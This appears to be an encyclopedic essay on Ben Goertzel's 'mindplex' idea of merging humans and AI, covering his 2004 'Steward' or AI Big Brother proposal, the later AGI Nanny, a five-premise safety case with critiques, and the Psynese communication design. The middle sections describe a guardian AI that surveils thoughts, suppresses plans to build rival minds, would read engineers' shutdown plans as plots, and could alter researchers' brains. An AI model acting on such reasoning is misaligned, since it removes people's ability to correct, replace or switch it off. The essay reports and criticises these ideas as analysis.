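# Mindplexes: joining humans and AI into a shared mind as a route to safe AGI

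## What a mindplex is and where the idea came from

A mindplex is a hypothetical mind whose parts are themselves minds. Its members might be people, AI systems or a mixture. Each member thinks and decides for itself, while the group also thinks and decides as a single mind with its own goals.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel introduced the concept of a mindplex in 2003. A year later he suggested that a worldwide mindplex of humans and AI could serve as a guardian, or "Singularity Steward", as the world approaches superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks. This matters for AI safety because humans would be part of the guardian, whereas most proposals have them supervise an AI from outside.

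### Two conditions

Goertzel, in *Mindplexes* (2003), sets two conditions for an intelligent system to count:

1. It consists of a collection of intelligent systems, each with its own "theater of consciousness" and its own autonomous control system. These members interact tightly, exchanging large quantities of information frequently.
2. The collective level also has a powerful control system and an active theater of consciousness.

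The theater metaphor comes from the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars, whose global workspace theory treats the brain as a collection of specialized processes that work mostly unconsciously. According to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, the actors on the stage represent the contents of conscious attention and the audience represents the unconscious processes. The actors broadcast to the audience to recruit its help. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* reproduces Baars's description of the stage's limited capacity: "only one consistent content can be dominant at any given moment".

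So the theory concerns what gets attention and which processes have access to it. It does not address why attention comes with experience, and a system could meet Goertzel's conditions if they are read as purely functional. His own example is also functional. In Novamente, the AI system his team was then building, the theater is a "moving bubble of attention", the set of knowledge items that uses most of the system's resources at a given moment and that all its reasoning processes can act on freely. In a mindplex, every member would have such a bubble, and the group would have another above these, containing whatever the group as a whole is attending to.

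Some people who heard the idea from Goertzel objected that human minds, or human social groups, are already mindplexes, but he thinks neither is. A single mind can be described as a collective, as Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, did in *The Society of Mind*, and as some personality psychologists do when they speak of subpersonalities. But in a healthy person the whole dominates, and the parts exist to serve it. In a society, the individuals dominate. A social group has some control over itself and perhaps some awareness, but it thinks much more crudely than its members do, and its intelligence acts mostly by influencing their individual minds.

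In a mindplex, the individual minds and the collective mind they form are both extremely powerful, and neither dominates. Goertzel describes it as a human mind whose subpersonalities are fully developed people who think entirely for themselves, or as a society so integrated that it has the kind of consciousness and self-control normally found in individuals.

The two numbered conditions do not include this balance, although the definition depends heavily on it. A collective that routinely overrode its members could meet both conditions as long as the members still had working theaters and control systems. Goertzel gives no measure of dominance that would distinguish such a collective from a real mindplex, and people would care about that difference most in a guardian of humanity.

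### Two routes, and the AI in the middle

Both of Goertzel's routes to a mindplex rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and he stresses the plurals. A chess program does not qualify because it has one goal in one narrow environment. An AGI would have to transfer knowledge between contexts and develop a practical understanding of itself and the world.

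On the first route, communication technology couples people more and more tightly, and an AGI at the centre of the network comes to hold the shared theater. The theater contains ideas that individual people built, or ideas that emerge from those. The AGI then pursues its own goals by conceiving further ideas that guide what people think and do. Goertzel stresses that it forces nobody. But anyone who wants to use the same databases, mailing lists and evolving vocabulary as everyone else has to use what the AGI produces, and so has to take part in its patterns. Opting out may be hard in practice, as it is with a messaging app that all your friends use. Devices that move thoughts directly between brains and computers would make the coupling tighter still.

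The second route needs only AI systems, which could exchange pieces of their knowledge directly in a medium that Goertzel calls Psynese. The server that stores their common concepts could be a mind in its own right. Goertzel expects AGIs to form mindplexes much more easily than humans do. There was little to test this on in 2003, when Novamente consisted of a 2,000-page design document and roughly 50,000 lines of code that implemented about a quarter of the design. He declined to speculate about the psychology of a Novamente mindplex because he would have had very little faith in the result. He also thinks the routes are likely to combine, with a family of closely linked AI systems forming one mindplex and acting as a member of a larger one that spans the whole network.

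On both routes, the collective level sits in a particular machine. Goertzel describes something closer to an AI that draws on everybody and talks back to them than to a diffuse group mind that arises from everybody at once. The collective's goals would therefore largely be the goals of that AI.

This raises a problem that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had been working on under the name Friendly AI. He wanted to design an AI that could rewrite its own source code, becoming more intelligent with each revision, while the part that makes it friendly to humans stayed fixed. Goertzel similarly wants the AGI at the centre of the network to improve itself, but he also wants to be sure that its goals are generally positive, "as opposed to, say, world domination".

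### The global brain

The human-AI mindplex is a version of an older idea, the global brain, in which people, computers and data form one developing intelligence. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French paleontologist and priest, wrote of a "noosphere", a sphere of human thought around the planet, decades before the Web. He died in April 1955, a few months before Minsky, Claude Shannon and others proposed the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a field. Undark's *Book Review* (2026) opens with these two events and discusses a new case for an AI-powered global brain.

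*World Wide Brain* (Goertzel, 2002) presented the internet as the first stage of a global Web mind. Goertzel expected this mind to appear first as an independent intelligence that interacts with humans but is fundamentally separate from them. Most people would join it later, through virtual reality, by moving their minds into computers, or by using the technology all the time.

In the 2003 paper Goertzel divides the development of the global brain into three phases:

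1. Computers and networks enhance human interaction. Goertzel placed the world of 2003 here, and thought the sharing of ideas and feelings could become much richer without leaving this phase.
2. The Internet becomes intelligent. Through engineering, self-organization or both, the network turns into a coherent mind, or into a set of minds living in their own digital environment.
3. The Singularity arrives: technology transforms intelligence itself, human and otherwise, in ways nobody can now comprehend. Present-day psychology and culture become about as relevant as the psyche of a goose is to modern society.

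The global mindplex belongs to Phase 2. Goertzel describes it as a network with ordinary client computers and commercial servers at the edges and clusters of AI servers at the core. Each cluster is a mind, and in many cases a mindplex. Together, the clusters drive the network by handing out problems and supplying intelligence to the rest of it.

He also suggests how to recognize the change. In 2003, the best way to explain events on the Net was through its parts, such as websites, email viruses and shopping bots. In Phase 2, explaining any one part will require reference to the whole. This is probably too weak a test for a mind. In a stock market crash, the state of the market is often the best explanation of why one company's shares fell, but few people conclude that the market is thinking. The test identifies systems with strong collective dynamics, while the definition of a mindplex also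 requires attention and control at the collective level. This difference matters in practice because people have begun to ask whether a global brain already exists. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) raises that question about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and also considers whether the people "wired in" have minds that extend beyond their heads.

Goertzel admits that belonging to a greater mind with its own feelings and ambitions is in some ways a frightening prospect. But he argues that nobody would be a mere neuron in it, because humans are far too complex and flexible for that role. He says a mindplex would control its members in more complex ways than a social group does, but not necessarily in more onerous ones. He doesn't describe a mechanism that would keep the control from becoming more onerous, and he acknowledges that "massive uncertainties lurk here".

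### How the term loosened

Goertzel found the concept hard to name and settled on "mindplex", which Yudkowsky had suggested to him privately. He has used the word for two decades, though not always with the same meaning.

The definition first changed within three years. *The Hidden Pattern* (Goertzel, 2006), a book on the philosophy of mind, defined a mindplex as a mind composed "at least in part" of units that are themselves minds. This definition no longer requires a theater at both levels. It also treats being a mind as a matter of degree, which reopens the question of whether societies qualify. Goertzel now held that a human society is a mind to some extent, although it gets less intelligence out of its resources than a typical person does. He counted even the population of the United States as a mindplex. He thought there would be much more "mindplexness" if a massive AI system took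 part in online discussions with instructions to promote the essential goals of humanity.

Goertzel returned to the stricter idea in a chapter with the neuroscientist Gabriel Axel Montes, *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence* (Montes and Goertzel, 2020). The chapter again describes individual constituents and an encompassing global brain that have cohesive theaters of consciousness at the same time. It adds evidence from reports of unusual states of consciousness, including ones in which several people feel that they have fused into a single experiencing whole. Such reports can show what people feel in these states, but not that a second mind was present.

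In January 2023, Goertzel's AI and blockchain project SingularityNET spun off a magazine named Mindplex. His launch essay (2023) described a mindplex as a mind more unified than human society but less unified than an individual. His example was a group of best friends in 2050 whose brain implants let them share every thought and feeling by "Wi-Fi telepathy". He hoped the magazine would grow into a kind of mindplex, with AI and blockchain tools helping its contributors toward an understanding that no single one of them has, though he conceded that in a way any subculture does this. He called the "proto-mindplexes" that form online by default troublingly tribal, narrow collective minds that live on social media filter bubbles.

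The loosest and most recent definition comes from *The Consciousness Explosion* (Goertzel and Montes, 2024), a popular book about the Singularity. In it, Goertzel describes a mindplex as a collection of individual minds, each with its own self-model, goals and knowledge, that can interface far more closely than humans can. They might inject thoughts into one another, hand over clones of themselves for study, or adopt each other's goals for a while. They could even fuse into a group mind and then separate again, changed by the experience.

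This definition differs from the 2003 conditions in two ways. It does not require a mind at the collective level, so two AIs that constantly swap thoughts would qualify even if no collective mind ever formed. It also allows the members to disappear for a time, since minds that have fused completely no longer have separate theaters. The guardian proposal needs the older definition, because a guardian must have its own goals and control, and the humans in it must keep theirs for their presence to offer any protection.

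### Between a tool and a merged mind

Minds can be joined much more loosely than this, as when a person uses a tool, or much more tightly, to the point where two minds become one. Goertzel's 2006 book suggests some rough criteria for telling a body part from a tool: a person always keeps a body part, it grows out of other body parts, and the person can both sense and act through it. An ordinary prosthetic limb falls in between, and one with good enough sensors and actuators is part of the body.

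Two papers describe different degrees of merger between human minds. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes couples at increasing degrees of merger, based on factors such as how stable the link is, how much each partner's thinking depends on the other's, and how much voluntary control each one keeps. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) covers artificially connected brains, from those that occasionally exchange information to those that are completely integrated. The mindplex fits among these cases roughly as follows.

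| Arrangement | What passes between the minds | Do the members stay separate? | Is there a mind at the collective level? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person with a tool | Nothing; there is only one mind | Does not apply | No |
| "Connected companions" (Zohny and Savulescu) | Calls and texts, through the ordinary senses | Yes | No |
| "Harmonized pair" (Zohny and Savulescu) | Some direct transfer of thoughts, occasional shared emotions | Yes | No |
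| Mindplex (2003 definition) | Large quantities of information, frequently | Yes | Yes |
| "Singular duo" (Zohny and Savulescu) | Everything, as between the two halves of one brain | No | Yes, and it is the only one |

A mindplex has to be strong at the level of its individual members and at the level of the whole, so the table is a little misleading in making it look like a stage on the way to fusion. Moving toward fusion normally means that the members lose control as the whole gains it, and Zohny and Savulescu would treat a low level of individual control as one sign of a deeper merger.

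The kind of link matters as well as its strength. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) sorts technologies by how directly they act on the brain and by how many directions information flows in. Software that pools the judgments of many users is indirect, but information flows through it in many directions. Most current brain-to-brain devices are direct but carry signals from a few senders to a few receivers. In this scheme, only direct technologies can produce a new joint entity. Goertzel's first route would produce one from people who only read and type, but only because an AI supplies the joint mind ready-made.

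Without such an AI, tighter links between people may merge them into a single mind. Sotala and Valpola argue that biological brain tissue apparently cannot support several separate processes of conscious attention in the same medium, so connecting two brains directly would probably produce one mind with one focus of attention, the reverse of a split-brain operation. Cutting the connection would give two minds again. To keep several centres of attention, they propose an exocortex, a prosthetic extension of the brain, through which people could pool their memories while each attended to different things. This would preserve the members as separate minds, but it would not by itself create the group's own centre of attention, which Goertzel's definition also requires and his mediating AI is meant to provide.

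## The proposal to make AGI safe by building it into a human collective

Goertzel came to see the mindplex as a guardian while asking what people should do if technology is about to change the nature of life and mind. He calls such a change a Transcension. It could happen quickly, as in the Singularity, or take thousands of years. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) sees two strong options for handling it, "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother", and presents the global mindplex as a version of AI Big Brother.

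### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

AI Buddha is an AGI that starts with a good ethical principle and rewrites itself repeatedly until it is vastly superintelligent. AI Big Brother is an AI dictator whose main goal is stability. It would keep the peace, maintain prosperity and stop humans from creating technologies that are too dangerous, including more advanced AI. Goertzel tentatively preferred AI Buddha, though he thought it riskier.

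The principle he had in mind for AI Buddha is Voluntary Joyous Growth, which means maximizing happiness, growth and choice. An AI that maximized only happiness might turn the universe into an endless wave of bliss with no minds left in it, so he adds growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But an AI that maximized only happiness and growth could painlessly replace humans, who are far from maximally happy, with better minds. He therefore adds choice, so that sentient beings decide their own destiny, even if they choose to be unhappy or to stagnate.

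This protects humans less than it seems to. The AI would weigh choice against happiness and growth, and when two beings want incompatible things, it would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. If a superintelligence wanted the matter and energy that humans live on, the AI could plausibly side with the superintelligence. Goertzel considered a version that puts choice first, but it settles conflicts the same way. He also liked that version less, because everyone could use their freedom to play video games in private worlds forever.

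Goertzel thought a rule as specific as "be nice to humans" was unlikely to survive while the AI kept rewriting itself, and that abstract principles had a better chance. This was also his main objection to Friendly AI. Yudkowsky wanted to preserve "humaneness", roughly the qualities that humans wish they had, and Goertzel thought this was too messy a set of habits to last through radical self-improvement. He had no experimental evidence for this and described it as an intuition. He wanted to test it on simple self-modifying AI systems before choosing between AI Buddha and AI Big Brother.

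### The steward

The argument for a guardian starts with the dangers of other technologies. Goertzel thought that advanced genetic engineering or molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, might one day let a moderately intelligent person destroy all life on Earth. He didn't expect people to give up technologies they find gratifying, or education to remove the impulse to destroy. Safeguards might work for some technologies, as they do for nuclear weapons because fissile material is hard to get, but a single technology without a good safeguard would be enough to destroy all life. He concluded that safeguards could only work if somebody watched the whole world.

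The watcher could control only actions that threaten humanity's survival, rather than everything people think and do, as in Orwell's *1984*. The steward would have this narrower job, which Goertzel suspected only an AGI could do. It would guide humanity as wisely as possible toward a Transcension, or away from one that would probably turn out badly.

It would be slightly smarter than humans in at least some ways. It would aim to keep itself and humanity roughly as they are, with local improvements such as less disease and starvation. It would want to become more intelligent only in response to an external threat, such as Goertzel's example of an alien invasion. He considered such a system much easier to engineer than an AI that stays benevolent while it transforms itself.

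The exception for external threats looks like a serious loophole. A rival AGI that is improving itself is a much more likely threat than an alien invasion, and it would give the steward a reason to enter the kind of self-improvement race that the steward exists to prevent.

The steward would analyze huge amounts of surveillance data to find out who is plotting against the established order and whose thinking might lead to dangerous technology. Perhaps it would work with human scientists on ways to scan brains worldwide in real time. It could then prevent thoughts of murder, of self-modifying AI, or of creating any being as intelligent as itself. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious AGI researchers. Goertzel said the idea grated against his values, but he respected it as a consistent option and possibly the best one, because he didn't think the present situation was safe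 either.

In the mindplex version, this guardian AGI would combine people's ideas with its own and pass the results back to them, as on the first route Goertzel described in 2003. Here the loop would include everyone on Earth, and the AGI would also collect the new thoughts people had in response. Goertzel compares the whole to a collective unconscious that has come alive. He would give it the goal of advocating Voluntary Joyous Growth while avoiding a premature Transcension.

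He doesn't explain how the AGI would choose among the thoughts it collects. He also doesn't distinguish between learning from people's thoughts and policing them, and a system that gathers everyone's thoughts for the first purpose already has most of what it would need for the second.

### When to build it, and who would

Goertzel concludes that researchers should first study AI below the human level, along with other Transcension technologies, as quickly and carefully as they can. They should then present their findings to the public and educate as many people as possible, so that many informed people can weigh in. If self-modifying AGI still looks too dangerous, for example because experiments suggest that such systems tend to become megalomaniacs, he would have people build a steward, "quite possibly of the Global Brain Mindplex variety", and continue the research very slowly. If the dangers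 look acceptable compared with the other dangers humanity faces, he would have them build AGIs as fast as possible and teach them good ethics.

Selected human scientists would experiment with the dangerous technologies alongside the steward. Any move toward a Transcension would need the agreement of both the steward and the vast majority of humans, and Goertzel would hard-wire this rule into the steward's control code.

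In 2004 Goertzel saw the human-AI mindplex as a fallback. He had been very excited about it in the late 1990s but lost some enthusiasm because it seemed dull next to a full Transcension. He came back to it when he noticed that it could serve as a steward.

The rule also depends heavily on how much someone values human survival. Goertzel wrote that leaving the universe a legacy of joy, growth and choice was "a lot more important" than whether the human race continues for millions of years. He also wrote that he would never act against his own species and had a strong personal bias in favor of its persistence. Still, someone who puts human survival first could look at the same experiments and find the danger unacceptable when Goertzel would go ahead.

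He wrote that if anyone ever creates a steward, it will most likely be a power bloc pursuing its own interests. He saw two ways around this. The world's political systems could become more rational and ethical, or a relatively small group with good intentions could build the steward first, perhaps an international team of scientists or a group within the United Nations. He hoped that a mindplex might itself help to create better institutions, but this is circular if better institutions have to come first. The remaining option, the small group, would need a lot of money, great skill at working together and "genuinely broad-minded positive ethical intentions", and outsiders would have no obvious way to check its intentions.

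### The safety case

Goertzel has not laid out the case for such a mindplex as a single argument. Put together from his writings between 2004 and 2024, it has five premises:

1. The AGI depends on humans for its survival, so it has a reason to keep them.
2. Human thought supplies much of the AGI's content, so its ideas stay close to human concerns.
3. People help to direct the AGI's self-improvement, which slows it down and makes it less likely to go in a bad direction.
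4. The public consents before the AGI leads humanity into a Transcension.
5. A takeover by machines means less if humans are gradually becoming the machines.

The premises about dependence, human thought and consent come from the 2004 essay. The premise about self-improvement comes from *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). The fifth comes from *The Consciousness Explosion*, where Goertzel writes that a takeover looks quite different if humans become machines slowly enough to feel that they are turning into a new kind of humanity. This premise depends on the third, because if the AGI improves much faster than people can change, the machines that take over will not be former humans.

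The second premise is about supplying material, which is different from deciding what happens to it. A novelist can draw on the lives of everyone in a village without giving the villagers any say in the plot.

#### Dependence

Goertzel discusses dependence in only half a sentence of the 2004 essay. He says the steward wouldn't need to be autonomous and that it would be natural for it to depend on humans for its survival. Presumably he means that people would run its power supply and repair its hardware.

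The steward's dependence on humans gives them control only if they can withdraw their help. To do that they would have to coordinate, and the steward's job includes finding people who are plotting against the established order. A group of engineers planning to switch it off would look like such a plot. The steward's dependence therefore gives humans less control the more thoroughly it can watch their thoughts.

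It also matters which people the AGI depends on. Keeping a data center running takes a few thousand people at most. If a power bloc built the steward, those people would be the bloc's employees, and everyone else would have no leverage. Dependence also gives the AGI a reason to keep humans alive and working, but not to keep them free.

Dependence might still help early on, while an AGI can't yet replace the people who maintain it. This would give people more time, but that is useful only if they use it to develop a more lasting safeguard, such as getting the AGI's goals right.

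#### Slowness

By 2012 Goertzel had moved from ruling out self-improvement to slowing it down. He and Joel Pitt, who worked with him on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI. A proof would probably require major advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness. It might also require a formal model of the physical world, if the result depended on the AGI's surroundings. They instead proposed nine ways to improve the odds, and said that none gave any guarantee.

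Two of the nine concern the mindplex directly. One is to minimize how much of its early self-improvement the AGI does in isolation. Goertzel and Pitt argue that the more the AGI engages with human minds and other AGIs while it changes itself, the less likely it presumably is to veer off in an unpredictable direction. They note that this is almost the opposite of "boxing", where developers confine an AI to a controlled environment with little contact with the outside world.

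The other is to link the AGI tightly to the global brain. It could control characters in online virtual worlds and learn from many people at once how they react to its behavior. Internet systems could also gather something like a consensus on human values, which developers could use to set the AGI's top-level goals. Goertzel and Pitt hoped to form this consensus by blending people's views rather than averaging them.

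The argument for slowness is reasonable, since people who see each change before the next one have more chances to notice a mistake. But Goertzel and Pitt say that this approach only works if developers give the AGI a strong motivation to consult people. Consultation would then depend on the AGI having good goals, and it could hardly protect people if those goals were bad. The approach would work best when a well-meaning AGI is about to damage itself by mistake or has misunderstood what people want.

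Consulting people also slows down only the AGI that does it. The steward proposed in 2004 would have dealt with this by forcibly stopping everybody else. Much of the original proposal's safety therefore came from the steward's police powers, and relatively little from pooling human thought. Without those powers, a mindplex would have to compete with AI systems that don't consult people.

Goertzel and Pitt returned to the steward under a new name, the "AGI Nanny". It would have at least human-level intelligence and great power to watch and police the world, but would not be inclined to modify itself radically. It would hold back advanced AGI and other risky technologies until people understood AGI and its ethics well enough, and then give up control. The 2004 proposal required the vast majority of people to agree before the steward could move on. The description of the nanny omits this condition,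 and it isn't clear who would judge when people understood enough.

They raised two problems themselves: how a nanny could come to power ethically, and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. They added that much the same software might serve for either a nanny or a rapidly self-improving AGI, so one team could be building the nanny while another rushed toward the Singularity with its own copy of the code. In the end they set the nanny aside and advised people to develop AGI sooner, while computers were still weak enough to keep progress slow and let ethical theory keep up. That advice has aged badly because it relied on weak hardware and modest funding, and by 2026 Goertzel himself was describing trillion-dollar companies focused on AGI.

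#### Consent

Under the 2004 consent rule, humanity can enter a Transcension only if both the steward and the people agree. Either side can therefore keep things as they are, which is a good feature for anyone worried about a rushed decision.

However, it applies only to ending the steward's rule, and nothing similar applies to starting it. Goertzel wanted to educate the public before anyone built a steward, and he hoped that a broad group of people would choose the ethical principles behind the effort. But once the research showed that self-modifying AGI was too dangerous, he advised building the steward and trying "like hell" to keep politics from sabotaging it. That politics might include people voting against having a steward.

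"The vast majority" is also vague. If it meant 90 percent, the Transcension could go ahead over the objections of about 800 million people. Goertzel knew that many people would want to go on living as they do now, and he thought a plan that tried to let them would meet less opposition. But he doubted that anyone could guarantee they'd be able to. The remaining options were to falsely promise that they could, to persuade people that the risk is worth taking, or to go ahead against most people's will. He chose persuasion because it respects free choice, and he was optimistic because people have eventually accepted nearly every technology.

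This is more honest than many plans for the future of humanity, but it treats consent as something to obtain for a conclusion already reached. In a mindplex, the AGI would also be feeding its ideas back to the people whose agreement it needs. The rule would mean little unless the public could realistically refuse for good.

### The objection from self-determination

Some people would object even to a steward that worked perfectly, with good intentions and sound judgment. *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014) argues that it would be unethical to create any intelligent agent that decides humanity's fate, because the will to determine our own lives is central to being human. Cortese was objecting to Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, and then act on it. Cortese doesn't apply the objection to a "Global AI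 Nanny", and even suggests that one might help to enforce international law on self-improving AI. But the argument covers any agent that decides humanity's fate, which seems to include a nanny.

Goertzel had answered a similar worry in 2004. In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, robots look after people so thoroughly that life becomes unbearable. Goertzel blamed the robots' values, since they cared infinitely about human happiness and not at all about human will. He argued that a steward could value free will as much as happiness, or more, and interfere only when people's choices seemed likely to endanger humanity's survival. Life under it might even be a kind of utopia, where people live in small city-states with others who share their tastes, free from want and violence, and make spectacular progress in mathematics, music and art.

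This would be better than living with Williamson's robots because the steward would interfere less often. But Cortese's complaint is about who decides, and the steward would still judge which choices are too dangerous. Goertzel's list of forbidden thoughts also includes creating any mind that could compete with the steward, so people could not even begin to plan a replacement.

A mindplex could give a better answer than a separate ruler could, because if the steward's decisions really grew out of its human members' thinking, humanity would to some extent be deciding its own fate. How far this is true depends on how much influence the members have, and Goertzel doesn't settle that in his description of the loop.

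Cortese's own proposal is to keep humans and AI roughly equal. Before each increase in its own intelligence, an AI would have to raise human intelligence to the same level, using neurotechnology, biotechnology or nanotechnology, and confirm the result with a test of equivalence. Nobody would ever be superintelligent compared with anyone else. Of these proposals, it ties the pace of AI progress most directly to the pace at which people can change.

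Cortese gives two reasons why an AI can change faster than a human. First, a person whose brain changed too much at once might lose the sense of being the same person, and an AI has no inborn fear of that. Second, an AI can improve itself by editing a file, while improving a brain also requires a way to physically alter its cells. An AI that waited for humans to keep up would therefore be delayed at every step by surgery, recovery and clinical trials.

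### What Goertzel holds now

Goertzel's position has moved recently. In October 2025 he published *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Goertzel accepts that nobody can rule out human extinction but thinks this does not justify predicting near-certain doom. He still places AGI inside the global brain, and he thinks its effects will depend on things people can influence: its cognitive architecture, who owns and controls it, and what it does while it is learning.

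This proposal no longer includes the guardian. Goertzel now wants thousands or millions of people to contribute to AGI and govern it through decentralized, open-source projects, including his own. He thinks this is safer because so many participants are unlikely to give AGI narrow, destructive goals. He calls halting development next to impossible, and he worries that fear will leave a small elite in control. In 2004 he had hoped a small, well-intentioned group would build the steward.

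He went into more detail in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, published on May 19, 2026. In Shapira's transcript, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel expects human-level AGI in about 2029, but possibly as early as 2027 or as late as 2032. He expects a massive increase in capability six to twelve months later, and a system far beyond humans one or two years after that. He says an AGI could make itself ten to a hundred times more efficient just by rewriting its software, and that changes to chip factories could then bring a similar gain.

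If that is right, an AGI will depend on people only temporarily, because once it can retool factories, it will soon be able to manage without most of those who maintain it.

Goertzel now also uses "mindplex" in a looser sense, much as in his 2024 book. He expects that after superintelligence arrives, there will be a decentralized network of superintelligent systems that coordinate much better than human societies can. He calls this network a mindplex, and humans are not among its members. When Shapira asked whether the minds in it would care about people, Goertzel said they would by default if developers designed the first AGIs well, but granted that a malevolent mindplex was also possible. Human safety would therefore depend on the AIs' values, as in Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, and no longer on humans being part of the collective.

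The experiments meant to decide between AI Buddha and AI Big Brother have started on a small scale. Goertzel's team has built OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a large language model with a logical memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes misunderstands what the user wants. It also sometimes breaks itself, so the team now has it try changes on a clone first. These failures are minor and the fix is sensible, but the agent doesn't yet have the goal system that Goertzel wants to test.

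He has made more progress with mathematics. He told Shapira he had convinced himself that a beneficial superintelligence could very probably keep its goals while modifying itself, because with enough computing power it could simulate the consequences of a change before making it. He hadn't managed to show the same for an AGI at about the human level, which can't model itself and the world nearly as well. He considers the period between the first AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous, because many people will try to use AGI for their own ends.

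Under the 2004 rule, this would seem to be a reason to build a steward, because the danger is greatest where nobody can show that an AGI's goals will hold. But when Shapira asked whether he would speed up or slow down AI research for everybody, Goertzel said he would speed it up, since he thinks his group can get to AGI first and everything would simply happen sooner. He called a rational, benevolent world government a pleasant idea for science fiction and said he couldn't see it happening in the next few years. Without something like it, the most likely builder of a steward is the power bloc he warned about in 2004.

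The 2004 rule also requires people to compare the danger of self-modifying AGI with the other dangers they face, but Goertzel no longer thinks anyone can estimate these dangers rationally. Asked for the probability that AI leads to doom, he answered "π percent". His answer is a fair criticism of false precision, but without such estimates people cannot use the rule to decide.

### What remains of a slow merger

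Goertzel's timeline conflicts most with the fifth premise, that humans could become the machines slowly enough to feel they were still themselves. He told Shapira that self-improvement would take six to twelve months rather than a week only because the AGI might be careful about changing itself. That caution would slow self-improvement by a factor of roughly 25 to 50. If a merger had to take 20 years for people to experience it as gradual, the AGI would have to improve itself another 20 to 40 times more slowly.

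A steward could cause that extra delay, if the world had one. So could an AGI that waited for its human partners at every step, as long as no other AGI overtook it. Alternatively, the merger could come first, with people already closely linked to computers and to one another when AGI arrives, but Goertzel's dates leave about three years for that.

In his recent book *The Consciousness Explosion*, Goertzel predicts that the global brain, rather than any individual AGI system, will become superintelligent. But in 2012 he and Pitt wrote that self-improving AGI would ultimately far surpass any system in which humans are a significant part, unless someone restricted its development. Both can be true if humans are still in the global brain when it becomes superintelligent but no longer contribute much to it.

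A more modest version of the proposal fits Goertzel's timeline better. People could work closely with a young AGI, teaching it, correcting it and supplying much of what it thinks about, in the hope that the values it picks up will last after it has outgrown its teachers. Goertzel now compares alignment to raising children, and he told Shapira that his three adult children had turned out to be pretty nice people. But children take about twenty years to overtake their parents, and they never become a thousand times more capable. By his own estimates, the first human-level AGI could outgrow its teachers within a year, while he still can't show that its values would last.

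## How members would share thoughts through a common vocabulary

The members of a mindplex have to exchange much more than people do in conversation. Goertzel described in detail how they could do this, but only for copies of the AI system Novamente. He then used that design as a metaphor for a mindplex that includes people.

### Novamente's network of knowledge

Novamente stores its knowledge in a network of items called Atoms. Some Atoms are nodes, which can hold a concept, a number or a program. The others are links, which relate Atoms to one another. For example, an inheritance link from "cat" to "animal" records that a cat is a kind of animal. A link can also point to another link, so the system can store a statement about a statement.

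Each Atom has a truth value and an attention value. The truth value combines the probability that a statement is true with the amount of evidence behind that probability. A system with data on ten cats and one with data on ten million might both estimate that 90 percent of cats like fish, but new evidence should change the first system's estimate much more. The attention value helps determine how much processing the Atom gets. Activation spreads along the links, as in a neural network, and a formula keeps updating each Atom's importance. This process produces the "moving bubble of attention" that serves as Novamente's theater. About two dozen AI methods work on the same network.

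Goertzel uses English words in his examples, but he warns that nearly all the Atoms in a real Novamente would have no simple English name. The concept "cat" might be a large, fuzzy cluster of nodes and links rather than a single node.

### Why a thought can't simply be copied

Two Novamentes would have trouble replacing language with a direct exchange of Atoms, because an Atom's meaning consists largely of its relationships with other Atoms. To send "cat" accurately, the sender must also send "animal", "fur" and "mouse", then everything linked to those, and so on. The network is so densely connected that the sender would have to include a copy of its entire mind in every message. Even if it didn't care about privacy, the processing load would be severe.

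The sender could cut off the links at some point, but that changes the meaning. If a node labeled "dangerous" arrives with no links, the receiver has to supply its own, and the two systems may agree that something is dangerous while meaning different things, as people often do.

### Psynese, step by step

In Psynese, AI systems still send pieces of their networks, but tie them to concepts they already share. A vocabulary server stores these shared concepts, which approximate the most important Atoms in the community. The server is a Novamente dedicated to helping the others communicate.

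Suppose that one Novamente wants to tell another that animals are dangerous. Goertzel marks a concept from the shared vocabulary with "/PV", and with that notation the exchange could go as follows:

1. The sender looks up "animal" on the server. The shared concept is close enough to its own, so it uses animal/PV.
2. It looks up "dangerous" and finds that the shared concept covers only things that attack. The sender also has disease in mind.
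3. It could look for another server with a better definition. Instead, it decides to send its own concept of "dangerous" along with some links that define it.
4. The message now contains a link from animal/PV to "dangerous", and links from "dangerous" to harmful/PV and contagious/PV.
5. If the shared concept of "harmful" is wrong too, the sender defines that as well. It stops when all the remaining terms are close enough to what it means.

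The length of the message depends on how far the sender's concepts differ from those in the shared vocabulary. Without that vocabulary, the last step would continue until the sender had sent everything it knows.

The sender has to judge when a shared concept is close enough to its own, but it doesn't know how the receiver will understand that concept. Goertzel answers that a receiver familiar with the vocabulary may already have thought about how the shared concepts differ from its own.

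A later version of the design handles the matching more carefully. It appears in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2013), a technical book on CogPrime, the AGI design behind OpenCog. Because words have several senses, the sender describes the concept it wants instead of just looking up a word. For example, it might describe a concept that the word "dangerous" denotes and that has associations with "harmful" and "contagious". The receiver looks at the concept's links on the server and searches its own mind for something similar, perhaps using different associations.

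The book suggests ranking the candidates by strength times confidence. A match with strength 0.8 and confidence 0.6 scores 0.48, so it ranks below a weaker match with better evidence, such as one with strength 0.6 and confidence 0.9, which scores 0.54. Each reference to a shared concept also includes a time, presumably because the server's concepts change as it learns. A receiver could then recover what "dangerous" meant when the sender used it, if the server keeps old versions of its concepts.

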